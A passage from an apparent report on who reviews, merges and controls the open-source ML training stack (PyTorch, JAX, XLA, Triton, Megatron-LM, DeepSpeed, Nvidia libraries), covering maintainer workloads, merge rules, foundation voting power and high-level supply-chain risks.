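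The bot also distorts the count of merged pull requests. Ecosyste.ms counts 623 of 44,850 pull requests as merged, but 18,337 have the label "Merged". This is probably because PyTorch's bot adds the change to the repository itself and then closes the pull request, which GitHub does not record as a merge. Ranking projects by GitHub's merge status would therefore make PyTorch appear to reject nearly all pull requests.

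Contributor counts are also inconsistent. In a presentation at its 2026 European conference, PyTorch (2026) claimed 1,250 new contributors in the previous 12 months. If all of them had written code for the main repository, more than nine in ten of the 1,352 committers would have been newcomers, which is hard to believe. The project may have counted people who reported bugs or worked on related repositories.

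Reviewers leave less of a record, but PyTorch's commit messages may be enough to measure how concentrated reviewing is. *Adding the maintainers approved in 2023Q1 Core Maintainers meeting*, a 2023 PyTorch commit, has a line naming its three approvers, Yang, Chintala and Dzhulgakov. If other commits follow the same format, a researcher could extract the approvers of every commit from one year and calculate what fraction had approval from at least one of the five busiest reviewers. The researcher would need to count each commit only once, because with three approvers per commit, the reviewers' individual shares add up to far more than 100%.

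The result would miss reviews inside companies. About 11% of the pull requests in the Ecosyste.ms index have the label "fb-exported", which marks changes that Meta's engineers exported from its internal code system. Outsiders can't tell how closely a colleague at Meta read such a change before it reached GitHub. An approval also records only that somebody agreed to the change, so two reviewers with the same number of approvals may have spent very different amounts of time reviewing.

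The number of people who can publish a release is even harder to establish. Publishing PyTorch requires access to several accounts, and different people may hold the credentials for each. The five Build + CI maintainers are the most likely to have them, but responsibility for a module does not necessarily include publishing credentials. If an automated job holds the credentials, anyone who can change that job could also publish through it.

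### The rest of the training stack

A confirmed, dated count of active maintainers is available only for PyTorch. The other parts of the stack need their own counts, but there is no comparable figure for JAX, XLA, Triton, NCCL, Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed. There is also none for two libraries that supply fast kernels: FlashAttention, which computes attention, and Nvidia's CUTLASS, a collection of building blocks for matrix multiplication.

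Knowing which company is behind a project partly shows who employs its maintainers. Nvidia publishes NCCL, Megatron-LM and CUTLASS. If only Nvidia employees can merge changes to them, *H* is 1 for all three, however many reviewers each has. *H* is also 1 for JAX and XLA if Google employs everyone who can approve changes to them. The number of reviewers still matters, because a company can replace one engineer out of fifty much more easily than one out of two.

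Commit counts would be a poor substitute for those numbers. When a company develops code internally and copies finished changes to GitHub, one engineer or an automated account may appear as the author of work that a large team wrote and carefully reviewed. Counts can also overstate how many people maintain the code, since a popular project may have hundreds of authors who each fixed a typo and one person who understands the difficult kernels. Few programmers can write fast GPU code, so the kernel libraries probably have fewer qualified reviewers than PyTorch, but that is a guess.

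A fair comparison would require a list of the people who can approve changes to each project, their employers on the same date, and a year of approval records. PyTorch has published enough for part of this comparison, so its weaknesses are easier to see than those of projects that publish less.

### How much reviewers have to read

If PyTorch's 54 module maintainers from version 2.6 had split the latest year's 17,009 commits equally, each would have had about 315 to approve, or more than one every working day. The actual load differs because maintainers come and go and some commits come from bots. Most maintainers also write code themselves.

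In May 2026 a member of the group that sorts PyTorch's incoming pull requests measured the growth in submissions because the group was under much heavier pressure. *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) reports that both regular and new contributors were submitting many more pull requests, and that merges had not kept up. The post conjectures that merges lagged because many of the new submissions were of low quality and because PyTorch was "already review bound", meaning that reviewers' time had limited how much it could merge even before the increase.

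*PyTorch Backlog Intelligence*, an unofficial page by a single user, cjc0013, counted 2,770 open pull requests and 15,437 open issues in mid-2026. At the past year's rate of about 47 commits a day, merging those pull requests would take about two months, even if no more arrived. This estimate is rough because the maintainers will reject or ignore many of them.

Outside contributors have complained about the delays. In July 2026, Partha-Shankar wrote in *Workflows never approved for a week* that a small fix to one of PyTorch's testing functions had been labeled a week earlier, but nobody had yet allowed the automated tests to run. PyTorch may require a reviewer's permission before it tests a newcomer's code. PyTorch's forum index lists several other complaints from 2026, including one about a pull request stuck for a month and another about having no way to escalate when reviewers do not answer.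 People whose changes went through quickly have no reason to post, so these threads can't show how common the problem is. In 2023, PyTorch gave contributors a single engineer to contact if nobody had sorted their request in time, so the bus factor for that step was close to 1.

AI coding tools are an obvious possible cause of the rise in submissions. They make it easy to produce a plausible change to code that the contributor barely understands, and regular contributors can use them as easily as newcomers. But the May post does not mention AI, and none of the most common pull request labels listed by Ecosyste.ms is for AI-written code. More users or support for more kinds of chip could also have increased submissions. To measure the effect of AI, PyTorch would need contributors to disclose their use of it, and those who submit the worst changes may be the least willing to.

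Overloaded reviewers can let the queue grow or read each change less carefully. The May figures suggest that they let the queue grow, since merges would have risen along with submissions if reviewers had started approving more. That is mildly reassuring for security, though a long queue also delays fixes from outsiders. The quality of review could still have fallen while the number of merges stayed stable, if reviewers now spend part of each day rejecting bad submissions and have less time for good ones.

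The May post proposes better filtering of poor submissions and more reviewers. The agenda for the core maintainers' August meeting included workflows for issues and pull requests, the coverage of core maintainer roles, and security. Recruiting reviewers would raise the bus factor and shorten the queue, but it would also give an attacker more accounts to aim at. Suppose that each reviewer has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one of *n* reviewers does so is

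$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

or about 0.5% for five reviewers and 5% for 54. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real risks are not independent when many reviewers share an employer. The extra risk would be smaller if PyTorch required two approvals for sensitive code, because one stolen account would no longer be enough, but every such change would then take up the time of two reviewers.

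## Who controls PyTorch?

PyTorch's technical rules give reviewers the right to approve changes. The PyTorch Foundation, which took over the project's money and name from Meta in September 2022, has almost no part in those rules. The foundation's board, where companies have seats, therefore shares control of PyTorch with the maintainers, who hold their positions as individuals.

### The foundation's board

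The PyTorch Foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects. Under the February 2025 version of its charter, a Governing Board approves the budget, elects officers, sets the foundation's policies and protects the PyTorch trademark. Each company that joins as a premier member appoints one representative to the board. General members, a lower tier, get one representative for every ten companies, up to three, and the board chooses them from the members' nominees.

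The charter bars the board from technical management. It can't set the rules for contributing, decide how someone becomes a maintainer or change the software's licence. The one exception is that the board can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer if four-fifths of its members agree.

A Technical Advisory Council coordinates the foundation's projects and recommends where to spend money. Each premier member appoints one person to it, and so does the technical leadership of each participating project. The council's chair has a seat on the board. The council can't approve or reject changes to PyTorch.

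The board also has limited power over money and trademarks. The Linux Foundation or its affiliate LF Projects owns the trademarks. The Linux Foundation also holds the funds, has the final say over how they are used, and can veto changes to the charter.

### Meta's votes

Meta began with more votes than all the other companies combined. The charter sets its votes at a multiple *k* of everyone else's total, which gives it a share of

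$$\frac{k}{1+k}$$

For the year from September 2022, *k* was 1.2, so Meta had 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, of the votes. For the year from September 2024, *k* was 0.8, which gave Meta about 44%. Since September 2025, Meta has had one vote, like every other member.

Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* lists the six companies on the founding board: AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The table shows each company's weight.

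| Year starting 14 September | Meta's weight | Meta's votes | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.2 times the others' total | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| 2023 | None given | — | — |
| 2024 | 0.8 times the others' total | 4 of 9 | 44% |
| 2025 onwards | One vote | 1 of 6 | 17% |

The missing year looks like a drafting mistake. The charter's default is one vote per member, so read literally, Meta's share fell to 17% in 2023 and rose again to 44% a year later, which would be a strange way to plan a handover. The gap doesn't affect votes today.

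In the first year, Meta could pass any ordinary motion by itself. Amending the charter takes two-thirds of the votes, so Meta couldn't do that alone, but it could block any amendment. It could still do so when its share of the votes fell to 44%, because everyone else together had only 56%. If the same rules already applied in February 2025, that month's amendment must have had Meta's support.

Meta lost this veto in September 2025. The other five members of the six-member board could then amend the charter or remove the lead maintainer over Meta's objection. The foundation has since added members, and each new board seat reduces the weight of Meta's single vote.

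In its 2022 announcement, Meta promised that a diverse group of board members would make decisions openly. The first year fell short of that promise, because Meta held a majority on the board and the board met in private unless it voted otherwise. Meta has since given up its majority, and formally it now has no more power over the foundation than Nvidia or AMD.

### Who decides on code

PyTorch's governance rules set out the same hierarchy of maintainers in versions 2.1 and 2.3 of its documentation. Module maintainers review and approve changes to their own parts of the code. They can also dispute decisions in other modules, and if the groups can't agree, the core maintainers decide. The core maintainers can also veto any decision by a module's maintainers. If the core maintainers can't agree, the lead core maintainer decides.

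No company has a reserved place in this hierarchy, and maintainers keep their positions when they change employers. According to PyTorch, the project separates technical governance from business governance so that nobody can "buy their way into" technical decisions. A company can get a seat on the foundation's board through premier membership, but the seat gives it no right to merge code and so would be of little use to an attacker.

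The core maintainers also administer PyTorch's GitHub organisation, the account that contains its repositories. This gives them more practical power over the code than the board has. Under the rules, maintainers should use pull requests rather than push changes directly, though administrators can often get around such rules.

Under the project's rules, an ordinary change needs only one approval from a core or module maintainer, preferably one who knows that part of the code. An expert who was left out of the review may later undo the change. Larger changes, such as removing a core feature or breaking compatibility with older programs, require a public discussion first. The same maintainers then decide, and the rules don't require a second approval.

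PyTorch's merge bot reads these rules from a file. Each entry names a set of files and the people who can approve changes to them. In an older copy, PyTorch's *[GHF][BE] Move merge rules to yaml (#84065)*, the entry for core maintainers names four people who could each approve a change to any file in PyTorch: Chintala, Chanan, Yang and Dzhulgakov.

PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized. (#82736)* made this file the authoritative list of maintainers because it "actually defines permissions". An attacker who could edit the file could therefore give a fake account the right to approve code. The file is in one of the project's CI folders, and under the first version of the rules, either of two engineers could approve a change limited to those folders. One of them, Eli Uriegas, is still a Build + CI maintainer. The current entry may be stricter, but PyTorch still requires a change to the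 file whenever someone joins the Build + CI group.

### Can people outside Meta merge changes?

The rules for PyTorch 2.1 said that only Facebook employees could trigger the process for committing code, but this restriction was probably already out of date when that version came out in late 2023.

Edward Yang (ezyang, 2021) explained in *The PyTorch open source process* that only Facebook employees could merge changes on GitHub because of how the company used PyTorch. Facebook ran its own systems on the newest public code, and a tool copied commits between GitHub and the company's internal repository. This spared Facebook from importing months of changes at once, which it had found difficult. But it also meant that a merge on GitHub changed Facebook's internal code, which only employees could change.

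Maintainers at other companies had to use a workaround to get changes merged, according to an archived PyTorch note. They typed a command to a bot, which alerted an on-call Facebook engineer, who merged the change after a cursory review. Facebook mostly relied on the outside maintainer's judgement, but one of its employees still had to carry out the merge.

Around 2022, PyTorch began merging some changes on GitHub before copying them into Meta's code. *Add GitHub merge rules (#71514)* initially covered the CI files, some code that generates fused kernels for Nvidia GPUs, and the exporter for ONNX, a format for moving models between programs. By the end of August 2022, PyTorch's *Bot commands* described a general command for merging any approved change that met the rules. Later, *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module (#96657)* allowed contributors outside Meta to approve changes to that module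 without involving anyone at the company.

PyTorch contributors can now generally use a bot to merge their own changes once they have an approval. In mid-2026, praful-srinivasan-02 asked for help with a change that had been waiting for a month (*PR stuck since a month*), and the person who requested the merge explained this in reply.

Code can still change between approval and merging. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) is a tool that takes approved pull requests through the remaining tests. If a test fails, the tool prompts Claude to fix the problem, and Claude may add its own commit. The tool then posts a summary of Claude's work and waits for someone to give the merge command. That person can check any new code, which was added after the original approval.

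Meta also has its own route into the project. PyTorch added a group called "metamates", apparently Meta staff, to the merge rules so that engineers could develop a change in both Meta's internal review tool and GitHub. Meta also uses parts of the merge script from ExecuTorch, PyTorch's sister project for phones and other small devices. According to a comment in the script, its functions for reading and matching merge rules are used in Meta's internal workflows. Outsiders can merge without an employee's help, but Meta's internal systems remain closely tied to the public ones.

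In May 2026, the PyTorch team planned to build an open-source version of RADAR, a Meta system that automatically approves changes it classifies as low-risk (PyTorch, 2026). Only maintainers who can already approve changes to the affected files would get these automatic approvals. The team says that Meta's internal experience with RADAR has been good and that the standard for merging will stay the same. But today a maintainer who writes a change normally needs someone else to approve it. Under the new system, an attacker who stole one maintainer's account could get a change merged without deceiving a second person, as long as RADAR classified it as low-risk.

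The other plan would require some changes to have the approval of the code's owner. If the owner did not respond within a set time, ordinary review would be enough. This would stop an author from rushing a change past the owner, though an attacker could still wait until the owner was away.

### Replacing the lead maintainer

The lead core maintainer makes the final decision in technical disputes and confirms new core maintainers. Either four-fifths of the foundation's board or 75% of the core maintainers can vote to remove the lead.

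With nine core maintainers, as in August 2026, a 75% vote to remove the lead takes seven votes. Meta probably employed between four and six of the nine. Voting together, they could block a removal, since that takes only three votes, but they would need at least one ally to force one. The board's threshold is slightly higher, at four-fifths, and its voters are competing chip and cloud companies, so the lead's own colleagues have less influence there. It is hard to imagine that many of these companies agreeing to remove the lead unless the lead had done something very serious.

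A lead who expected to lose the maintainers' vote could try to dismiss some opponents beforehand, because one passage in the rules makes the lead responsible for removing core maintainers. Another passage, however, gives the final decision on removals to the core maintainers as a group. If a lead did try this, the board's power would be a useful backup.

It is also unclear how the two routes fit together. The charter refers to "any removal or replacement" of the lead by four-fifths of the board. This could mean that the board can remove or replace the lead on its own, or that it must approve every change of lead. Under the technical rules, the core maintainers elect a successor by ranked-choice voting, and the board has no role.

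PyTorch went through a leadership succession in 2025 and 2026. Chintala left Meta in November 2025, as the technology news site The Stack reported in *PyTorch co-creator steps down from foundation, leaves Meta*. But he did not immediately give up his technical position, and PyTorch still listed him as lead core maintainer on 14 April 2026, about five months later.

He then told the core maintainers that he wanted to step down. They met on 2 May and elected Alban Desmaison. *Lead Core Maintainer Change* describes this as the core maintainers' own vote, which fits the reading that the board can remove a lead but does not have to approve each new one. By June, PyTorch had also dropped "BDFL" ("benevolent dictator for life", a common joke in open-source projects) from the lead's title, but this change alone does not reduce the lead's powers.

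For about six months, the person with the final say over PyTorch did not work for Meta. This is good evidence that the position belongs to a person, not a company. It is weaker evidence that Meta has lost influence, because Chintala had spent years there and the core maintainers replaced him with someone who was probably still a Meta employee.

### The foundation's growth

The foundation hosted only PyTorch until May 2025, when it added DeepSpeed and vLLM, a program for running finished models. Ray, which spreads computing work over many machines, joined that September. By February 2026 the foundation had 33 member organisations, nearly twice as many as about two years earlier, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026).

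That month Mark Collier became executive director. He had founded OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project, and the foundation that grew out of it. His predecessor, Matt White, became the PyTorch Foundation's chief technology officer. Collier oversees finances, membership, staff and events. White supports the advisory council, the hosted projects and the testing infrastructure, but neither job includes the right to approve code.

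Collier (2026), in *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, promised to run the foundation "without privileging any single contributor, vendor, or use case". He also warned that PyTorch could unintentionally come to favour one company's hardware if that hardware got the best performance, documentation or attention. At OpenStack he had watched users delay upgrades or keep private patches to protect themselves from unstable releases, which gradually fragmented the project. Frontier developers who pin old versions or maintain private forks could fragment PyTorch in the same way.

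A larger membership makes it harder for one company to dominate the board. It has much less effect on who writes and reviews PyTorch, because new members vote on budgets, not on code.

### Meta's remaining influence

Meta said in 2022 that it would keep investing in PyTorch, that it had committed hundreds of engineers to the framework, and that the transfer to the foundation would not change the code or how developers worked. PyTorch had begun allowing outsiders to merge code before the transfer, so the foundation is not solely responsible for that change.

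Meta's clearest special advantage today is that a public change to PyTorch can be reversed for breaking Meta's private code. PyTorch's May 2026 plan acknowledges that this sometimes happens to outside contributors' changes. The contributor then gets whatever part of the error message Meta can share and has to work out the rest. In a forum thread, *What to do if your merged PR got reverted?*, one contributor complained that the reverted commit came with no explanation beyond what looked like Meta's internal ticket numbers.

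In 2022, only Meta employees could tell PyTorch's merge bot to revert a change. That restriction may no longer apply, but the reverts continue. A change can pass every public test, get a maintainer's approval, and still be reverted because of code its author can't see. No governance rule gives Meta this power.

The practice has a reasonable defence. Most projects would hesitate to keep a change that broke one of their largest users, and Meta's systems may catch faults before a release reaches everyone else. But outsiders have to take Meta's word that a change caused a failure. PyTorch plans to have an AI agent turn each internal failure into a small public test that passes without the change and fails with it. Contributors could then see the problem, and the project would keep the test to catch similar mistakes.

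Meta also influences what gets built, because its managers decide what its engineers work on. In 2021 ezyang wrote that most full-time PyTorch developers worked at Facebook, although Nvidia, Intel, Microsoft, AMD, Google, Amazon and others also paid people to work on it. That information is now five years old. Other companies influence PyTorch in the same way, and a chip maker naturally asks its engineers to improve support for its own chips. But a company with more engineers can advance more of its priorities, even if every reviewer is fair.

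Paying for PyTorch's testing is another source of influence. Luca Antiga, who chairs the advisory council, put the cost of PyTorch's CI at more than $1.5 million a month in a January review from the PyTorch Foundation (2026). Meta and Amazon Web Services paid the most, followed by Nvidia, AMD and others. Two of the council's working groups are trying to cut the cost and spread it over more companies and cloud providers, so the foundation evidently sees the current arrangement as a problem.

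Meta has little control over PyTorch through the foundation, where it has one vote on a board that can't manage the code. It could do far more damage by leaving and reassigning its engineers and much of the testing budget. The project would then have to replace both while still merging about fifty commits a day.

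## Who controls JAX, XLA, Triton, Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed?

Google controls JAX and XLA, and Nvidia controls Megatron-LM. Triton and DeepSpeed have each moved from a company's GitHub account to their own, but only DeepSpeed has a foundation's support.

Control of these projects depends partly on where the authoritative copy of the code is, meaning the one that is kept when two copies differ. People with merge rights on GitHub decide what goes into the code if the authoritative copy is there, but they have much less control if it is inside a company and the GitHub repository only mirrors it.

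### XLA

Google keeps the authoritative copy of XLA, the compiler that turns JAX code into kernels, in an internal repository and uses a tool called Copybara to move code between that copy and GitHub. When an outsider's pull request is approved on GitHub, Copybara imports it into Google's repository. Google then tests it with private code belonging to Google and other hardware vendors, according to OpenXLA's contribution guide. If the tests pass, the change enters the internal repository under the contributor's name. Copybara then adds a matching commit to GitHub and closes the pull request without marking it as merged.

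The published commit may differ from the approved pull request. OpenXLA's *Copybara quirks* gives the example of Copybara reformatting code on import. Most differences are probably this minor. But to check that nobody had added a line after approval, a researcher would have to compare the two versions and discard the formatting changes. The added line would be visible because the final commit is public.

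Only Google employees can start the internal part of this process, according to a governance draft from OpenXLA, the wider compiler project that includes XLA. The draft describes their role as "janitorial", meaning that they are supposed to merge approved changes promptly, not judge them again. Similarly, until about 2022, a Facebook employee had to merge changes to PyTorch that outside maintainers had approved. The draft also mentions Google's plans to let outsiders commit to XLA. Google would then have to give them a route into its repository or move the authoritative copy to GitHub.

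### JAX

JAX has its own GitHub organisation, jax-ml, but contributors must sign Google's Contributor License Agreement, under which they keep their copyright and let Google use and redistribute their work. A human reviewer must read and approve every change. A maintainer then labels it "pull ready", which starts a larger set of tests on GPUs and TPUs. The detailed results are private, so the maintainer has to tell the contributor about any failures.

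An approved change to JAX probably goes through Google's internal review system before it merges on GitHub. JAX's guide does not describe how approved changes are merged, but Orbax's *How to Contribute* describes the process for Orbax, Google's library for saving copies of a JAX model during training. An Orbax change labeled "pull ready" is imported into the internal system and merges on GitHub only after someone submits it there. JAX uses the same label, and Google is the steward of both projects.

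JAX has stricter rules than PyTorch on AI-written code. Contributors to JAX may use coding assistants, but they must understand and be able to explain whatever they submit. JAX bans agents that write code and open pull requests by themselves, and asks people not to send many pull requests in quick succession. The ban mainly protects reviewers' time, since an attacker would lie about using an agent. PyTorch's mergedog tool uses Claude to repair approved changes that fail their tests.

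A new file in JAX's repository doesn't automatically end up on users' computers. The project builds several wheels, including separate ones for its compiled code and for Nvidia GPU support, from explicit lists of source files. To include a new file in a wheel, a contributor generally has to add it to one of these lists, which gives the reviewer a second chance to notice it. This does little against an attacker who edits a file already on a list.

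### OpenXLA's shared governance

Google planned to share control of XLA, starting with a special interest group, SIG OpenXLA, within the community around TensorFlow, Google's older framework. TensorFlow's proposal for the group kept XLA's existing maintainers and Google's contributor agreement. In December 2022, theadactyl proposed fuller rules in *RFC* and invited comments until 13 January.

Those draft rules closely followed PyTorch's, with the same three levels of maintainers and no seats reserved for companies. A newcomer could become a module maintainer after doing enough good work and gaining the support of at least three existing contributors or maintainers. Maintainers would also have had to withdraw from a decision if it would benefit their employer's competing product at OpenXLA's expense, which would have mattered because the project's participants sell rival chips.

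In March 2023, Google's *OpenXLA is ready to accelerate and simplify ML development* set out broader principles. Small groups would decide by consensus, the public could follow their reasons, and the people who contributed the most time and energy would lead. Google paid the staff who already maintained XLA, so the last principle could have kept them in charge even without reserved seats.

The detailed rules never came into use. The draft is marked "effectively deprecated" at the top, with a more streamlined version promised. Much of it is unfinished, including the conditions for using OpenXLA's logo. A 2024 copy of OpenXLA's introductory page for XLA still listed the project's community spaces under TensorFlow's governance.

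StableHLO, another part of OpenXLA, is a common format in which frameworks pass models to compilers. Its developers work entirely on GitHub and can merge pull requests there directly. But OpenXLA's *StableHLO Governance* gave Google engineers the technical leadership in 2022 and left open governance as an aim. IREE, a compiler that Google listed as part of OpenXLA in 2023, is now a project of LF AI & Data, a Linux Foundation body, and has its own technical steering committee. Google's involvement in a compiler therefore doesn't rule out shared control, but XLA has not made a similar change.

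### Triton

Triton began in 2018 as the project of one Harvard doctoral student, Philippe Tillet, who started it because he was frustrated with how hard it was to tune matrix multiplication in CUDA. According to Nvidia's page *Philippe Tillet*, he joined OpenAI in 2020 to continue working on it. The repository was for a time in OpenAI's GitHub account, at openai/triton, but by August 2024 Ecosyste.ms had recorded its move to an organisation called triton-lang. The move doesn't show who administers that organisation or owns the Triton name, although the new address looks more independent.

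Triton's *Governance Structure* names Tillet as lead maintainer and lists eight core maintainers, including him, as of January 2025. Tillet and at least two of the others, Thomas Raoux and Paweł Szczerbuk, have worked on Triton at OpenAI. Nvidia's undated biographies, *Thomas Raoux* and *Paweł Szczerbuk*, describe the two as members of OpenAI's technical staff. OpenAI therefore has considerable influence over Triton, regardless of where the repository is hosted.

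Triton's lead, Tillet, has more formal power than PyTorch's. He settles disputes among the core maintainers, and he confirms and removes them. Triton's rules contain no procedure for replacing him. In PyTorch, the core maintainers or the foundation's board can vote the lead out.

Lei Zhang maintains the AMD code in Triton's main repository, while the core maintainers look after the Nvidia code. The code for Intel chips and the code for CPUs are in separate repositories, which have their own maintainers and aren't covered by Triton's governance rules. The core maintainers decide which chips' code belongs in the main repository and can move it out later. A company that trains on AMD chips therefore depends on a decision that the core maintainers could reverse, although they would need a good reason to upset such a large group of users.

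The Triton maintainers also warn contributors not to expect prompt reviews, because they reserve the right to put their own work first. They ask people who contribute on behalf of a company to have senior colleagues review the code beforehand. This saves the maintainers time, but they can't easily check how carefully those colleagues read the code.

PyTorch depends on Triton but does not govern it. PyTorch 2.13 required one exact version of Triton, yet Triton is not among the PyTorch Foundation's hosted projects. *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026) reports on those projects, which in December were PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed, Ray, Helion and Safetensors. If PyTorch's maintainers disliked a decision by Triton's maintainers, the foundation could object but not overrule it.

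Helion, which Meta contributed in April 2026, could make PyTorch's users somewhat less dependent on Triton. It is a higher-level language than Triton for writing kernels, and according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), it compiles to Triton, TileIR and eventually other systems. Developers who write in Helion could switch away from Triton without rewriting their kernels, as long as another of these systems supports their chip and runs fast enough.

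### Megatron-LM

Nvidia used to develop Megatron-LM in an internal repository. According to Nvidia's *Megatron-LM & Megatron Core*, the company announced in December 2025 that the library's core had moved to GitHub and that all development and CI now happened "in the open". The move may not be quite complete. SkillsMP's directory of instructions for AI coding agents contains notes copied from the repository, and these include directions for starting an internal CI system. Nvidia may be running some tests privately, or it may not have removed old instructions.

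The move did not give outsiders control. According to Nvidia's *How to Submit a PR*, a file maps each part of the code to a team of expert reviewers, and GitHub notifies the relevant teams when a pull request is ready. Changes to Megatron's core also need a final review from one of two further teams. Once all the required reviewers have approved a change, any member of a group called mcore-engineers can merge it. The group is probably made up of Nvidia employees.

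This is stricter than PyTorch's process, where one approval is usually enough. But Nvidia intends the final review to be lighter than the first, so it may add little protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that the experts would miss a well-hidden harmful change 30% of the time and the final reviewers would miss 90% of what got past the experts. The final review would then reduce the chance of missing the change only from 30% to 27%. The final reviewers could do better if they look for different problems.

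Nvidia's staff also have more ways to get a reviewer's attention. They can post in an internal chat channel, message a maintainer or book a meeting. Outsiders tag the engineer on call, whose main priority is helping them. Nvidia's *Contributing to Megatron-LM* promises a response within two business days but also mentions a backlog that goes back years. A bot marks requests as stale after 60 days without activity.

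Nvidia requires contributors to sign off on each commit to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The sign-off is a line of text with a name and email address, added with a git option. It helps Nvidia in a later copyright dispute, but it doesn't verify the contributor's identity.

### DeepSpeed

DeepSpeed has changed hands more than any of the others. Microsoft started it and contributed it to LF AI & Data, which accepted it as an incubation project. The code moved from Microsoft's GitHub organisation to a new one, deepspeedai. LF AI & Data's *DeepSpeed Home* was written during that transfer. DeepSpeed then moved to the PyTorch Foundation in May 2025.

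DeepSpeed joined the PyTorch Foundation as a hosted project. The foundation lets "ecosystem" projects keep their own governance, but hosted projects adopt the foundation's governance model and get operational support in return. DeepSpeed had already begun preparing for independence while still at Microsoft. A January 2025 copy of DeepSpeed's repository shows that the team added a governance file in November 2024 and updated its list of steering committee members in December.

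Some of the people who ran DeepSpeed have changed employers too. Olatunji Ruwase is listed as team lead on an older copy of Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* page but does not appear on a later one. The PyTorch Foundation named him as DeepSpeed's project lead when it accepted the project. He now works at Snowflake, a data company that joined the foundation in 2025. Snowflake's *Olatunji (Tunji) Ruwase* lists leading DeepSpeed at Microsoft as a previous job.

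DeepSpeed's *Граф коммитов*, on a Russian code-hosting site, shows that Masahiro Tanaka used a Microsoft address in a December 2024 commit. Navigara's *DeepSpeed* shows that by July 2026 he was signing commits from Anyscale, the company behind Ray. He was still doing substantial work on training mixture-of-experts models with DeepSpeed's memory-saving method. So at least one major contributor kept working on the project after leaving Microsoft. These commits don't show what share of the work Microsoft still pays for.

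The handover also affected security arrangements. Microsoft's security policy had covered DeepSpeed along with the rest of the company's code. The DeepSpeed project has proposed replacing that policy with its own form for reporting flaws privately. Reports would then go to people who know the code well but might lack the full-time security staff that Microsoft has. The PyTorch Foundation's recently formed Security Working Group could help. It works on supply-chain threats and on handling CVEs, the entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws.

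### The five projects compared

A dash again means that the detail lacks confirmation.

| | JAX | XLA | Triton | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub organisation | jax-ml | openxla | triton-lang | NVIDIA | deepspeedai |
| Steward | Google | Google | — | Nvidia | PyTorch Foundation |
| Who can merge | Probably Google staff | Google staff | Probably core and module maintainers | The mcore-engineers group | — |
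| Authoritative copy | Probably inside Google | Inside Google | GitHub | GitHub, since late 2025 | GitHub |
| Who publishes releases | — | — | — | — | — |
| Security policy | — | — | — | — | Own private reporting form, at least proposed |
| Outsiders' options if the steward changes course | Fork, without Google's private tests | Fork, without Google's private tests | Fork, as OpenXLA has done | Fork | Work through the foundation, or fork |

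The row for releases is the most worrying for anyone judging the risk of an attack. Triton and DeepSpeed both have release files in their repositories, but a written procedure doesn't show whose accounts can upload the finished package. The contribution guides for JAX and Megatron-LM cover neither releases nor how to report a security flaw. Google and Nvidia may handle both through company-wide rules, so the omission isn't evidence that they lack a policy. Triton's main folder has no security file, though the project could keep one elsewhere.

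### Does company control make a project safer?

A stranger who wants to merge code into XLA has to get a job at Google, which means passing interviews, giving an identity that passes a background check, and working under a manager. Under the abandoned OpenXLA rules, a stranger could have become a module maintainer by making good contributions and winning the support of three people in the project. Dropping those rules disappointed anyone who wanted shared control, but it probably made XLA harder to infiltrate.

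An attacker with a stolen GitHub account could commit harmful code to the public copy, but it would not reach Google's internal copy unless Copybara or an employee imported it. Someone might notice the mismatch between the two copies, but anyone who downloaded the code from GitHub before then would still be exposed.

These defences do much less against a malicious Google employee, who has already passed the interviews and can reach the internal repository. Outsiders can read the resulting commit, but they can't see who reviewed it at Google or what the reviewers discussed. They also have to trust what employees tell them about private tests. If a Google engineer asks a contributor to change a line because an internal test failed, the contributor can see that the check failed but may have no way to confirm that the line caused the failure.

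DeepSpeed now has roughly the opposite strengths. Its leading contributors no longer all work for Microsoft, so an intruder in one company's network would reach fewer of them. Users can follow its discussions and commits on GitHub. But contributors no longer need a particular employer to gain influence, which a patient attacker could exploit.

Outsiders also depend on the priorities of the company that controls a framework. Google could decide that JAX no longer needs to run well on Nvidia GPUs, and no outside user, including Anthropic, would have a vote. Nvidia has little reason to make Megatron-LM fast on AMD chips. Foundations don't fully solve this problem, because somebody still has to pay the engineers, but a foundation can recruit other companies when one loses interest.

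As a last resort, an unhappy user can fork the project. XLA and DeepSpeed use the Apache 2.0 licence and Triton uses the MIT licence, both of which let anyone copy and modify the code. OpenXLA created its own fork of Triton in 2023 and was still updating it in February 2026. This gives XLA's developers some control over when they adopt Triton's changes. But maintaining a fork of one dependency is much easier than taking over XLA itself. A group that forked XLA would lose access to Google's private tests and most of the people who understand the compiler, and it would need to keep up with every new chip.

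DeepSpeed changed stewards with far less trouble because Microsoft cooperated by giving up the repository. Some of the project's leading people also kept contributing from new employers. A project's prospects would be much worse if its steward stopped investing but refused to give up the name and package accounts. Users could copy the code, but everyone who installed the package under its old name would still get the steward's version.

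A company can review changes in public and still control a framework. Nvidia has reviewed Megatron-LM changes on GitHub since December 2025, and its own reviewers still make the final decision. If only Nvidia employees can merge changes, an attacker still needs a job there or an employee's account to merge code. Outsiders can also see which teams approved a change and what they asked for. Google could do the same for XLA, but it would first have to separate the public compiler from the private code that it tests with the compiler.

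## How far do training runs depend on Nvidia's own libraries?

Developers can train on Nvidia chips without Megatron-LM, but every run on those chips needs Nvidia's driver, and nearly all need its compiler tools. Most also use several Nvidia libraries. Nvidia publishes the source code of some, including NCCL, but not of cuBLAS or cuDNN, which do much of the arithmetic in an ordinary PyTorch run.

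A dash in this table means that the detail lacks confirmation.

| Layer | What it does | Public source? | Licence | Can users rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Connects programs to the GPU | Part of the Linux version, since 2022 | MIT or GPL for the public part | Only the public part |
| CUDA toolkit | Compiles and inspects GPU code | Mostly no | Free to use; bans reverse engineering | No |
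| cuBLAS | Multiplies matrices | No | Same as the toolkit | No |
| cuDNN | Runs attention, convolution and similar operations | Only a thin front end | Similar to the toolkit | No |
| NCCL | Combines data across GPUs | Yes | BSD, at least for older versions | Yes, with CUDA |
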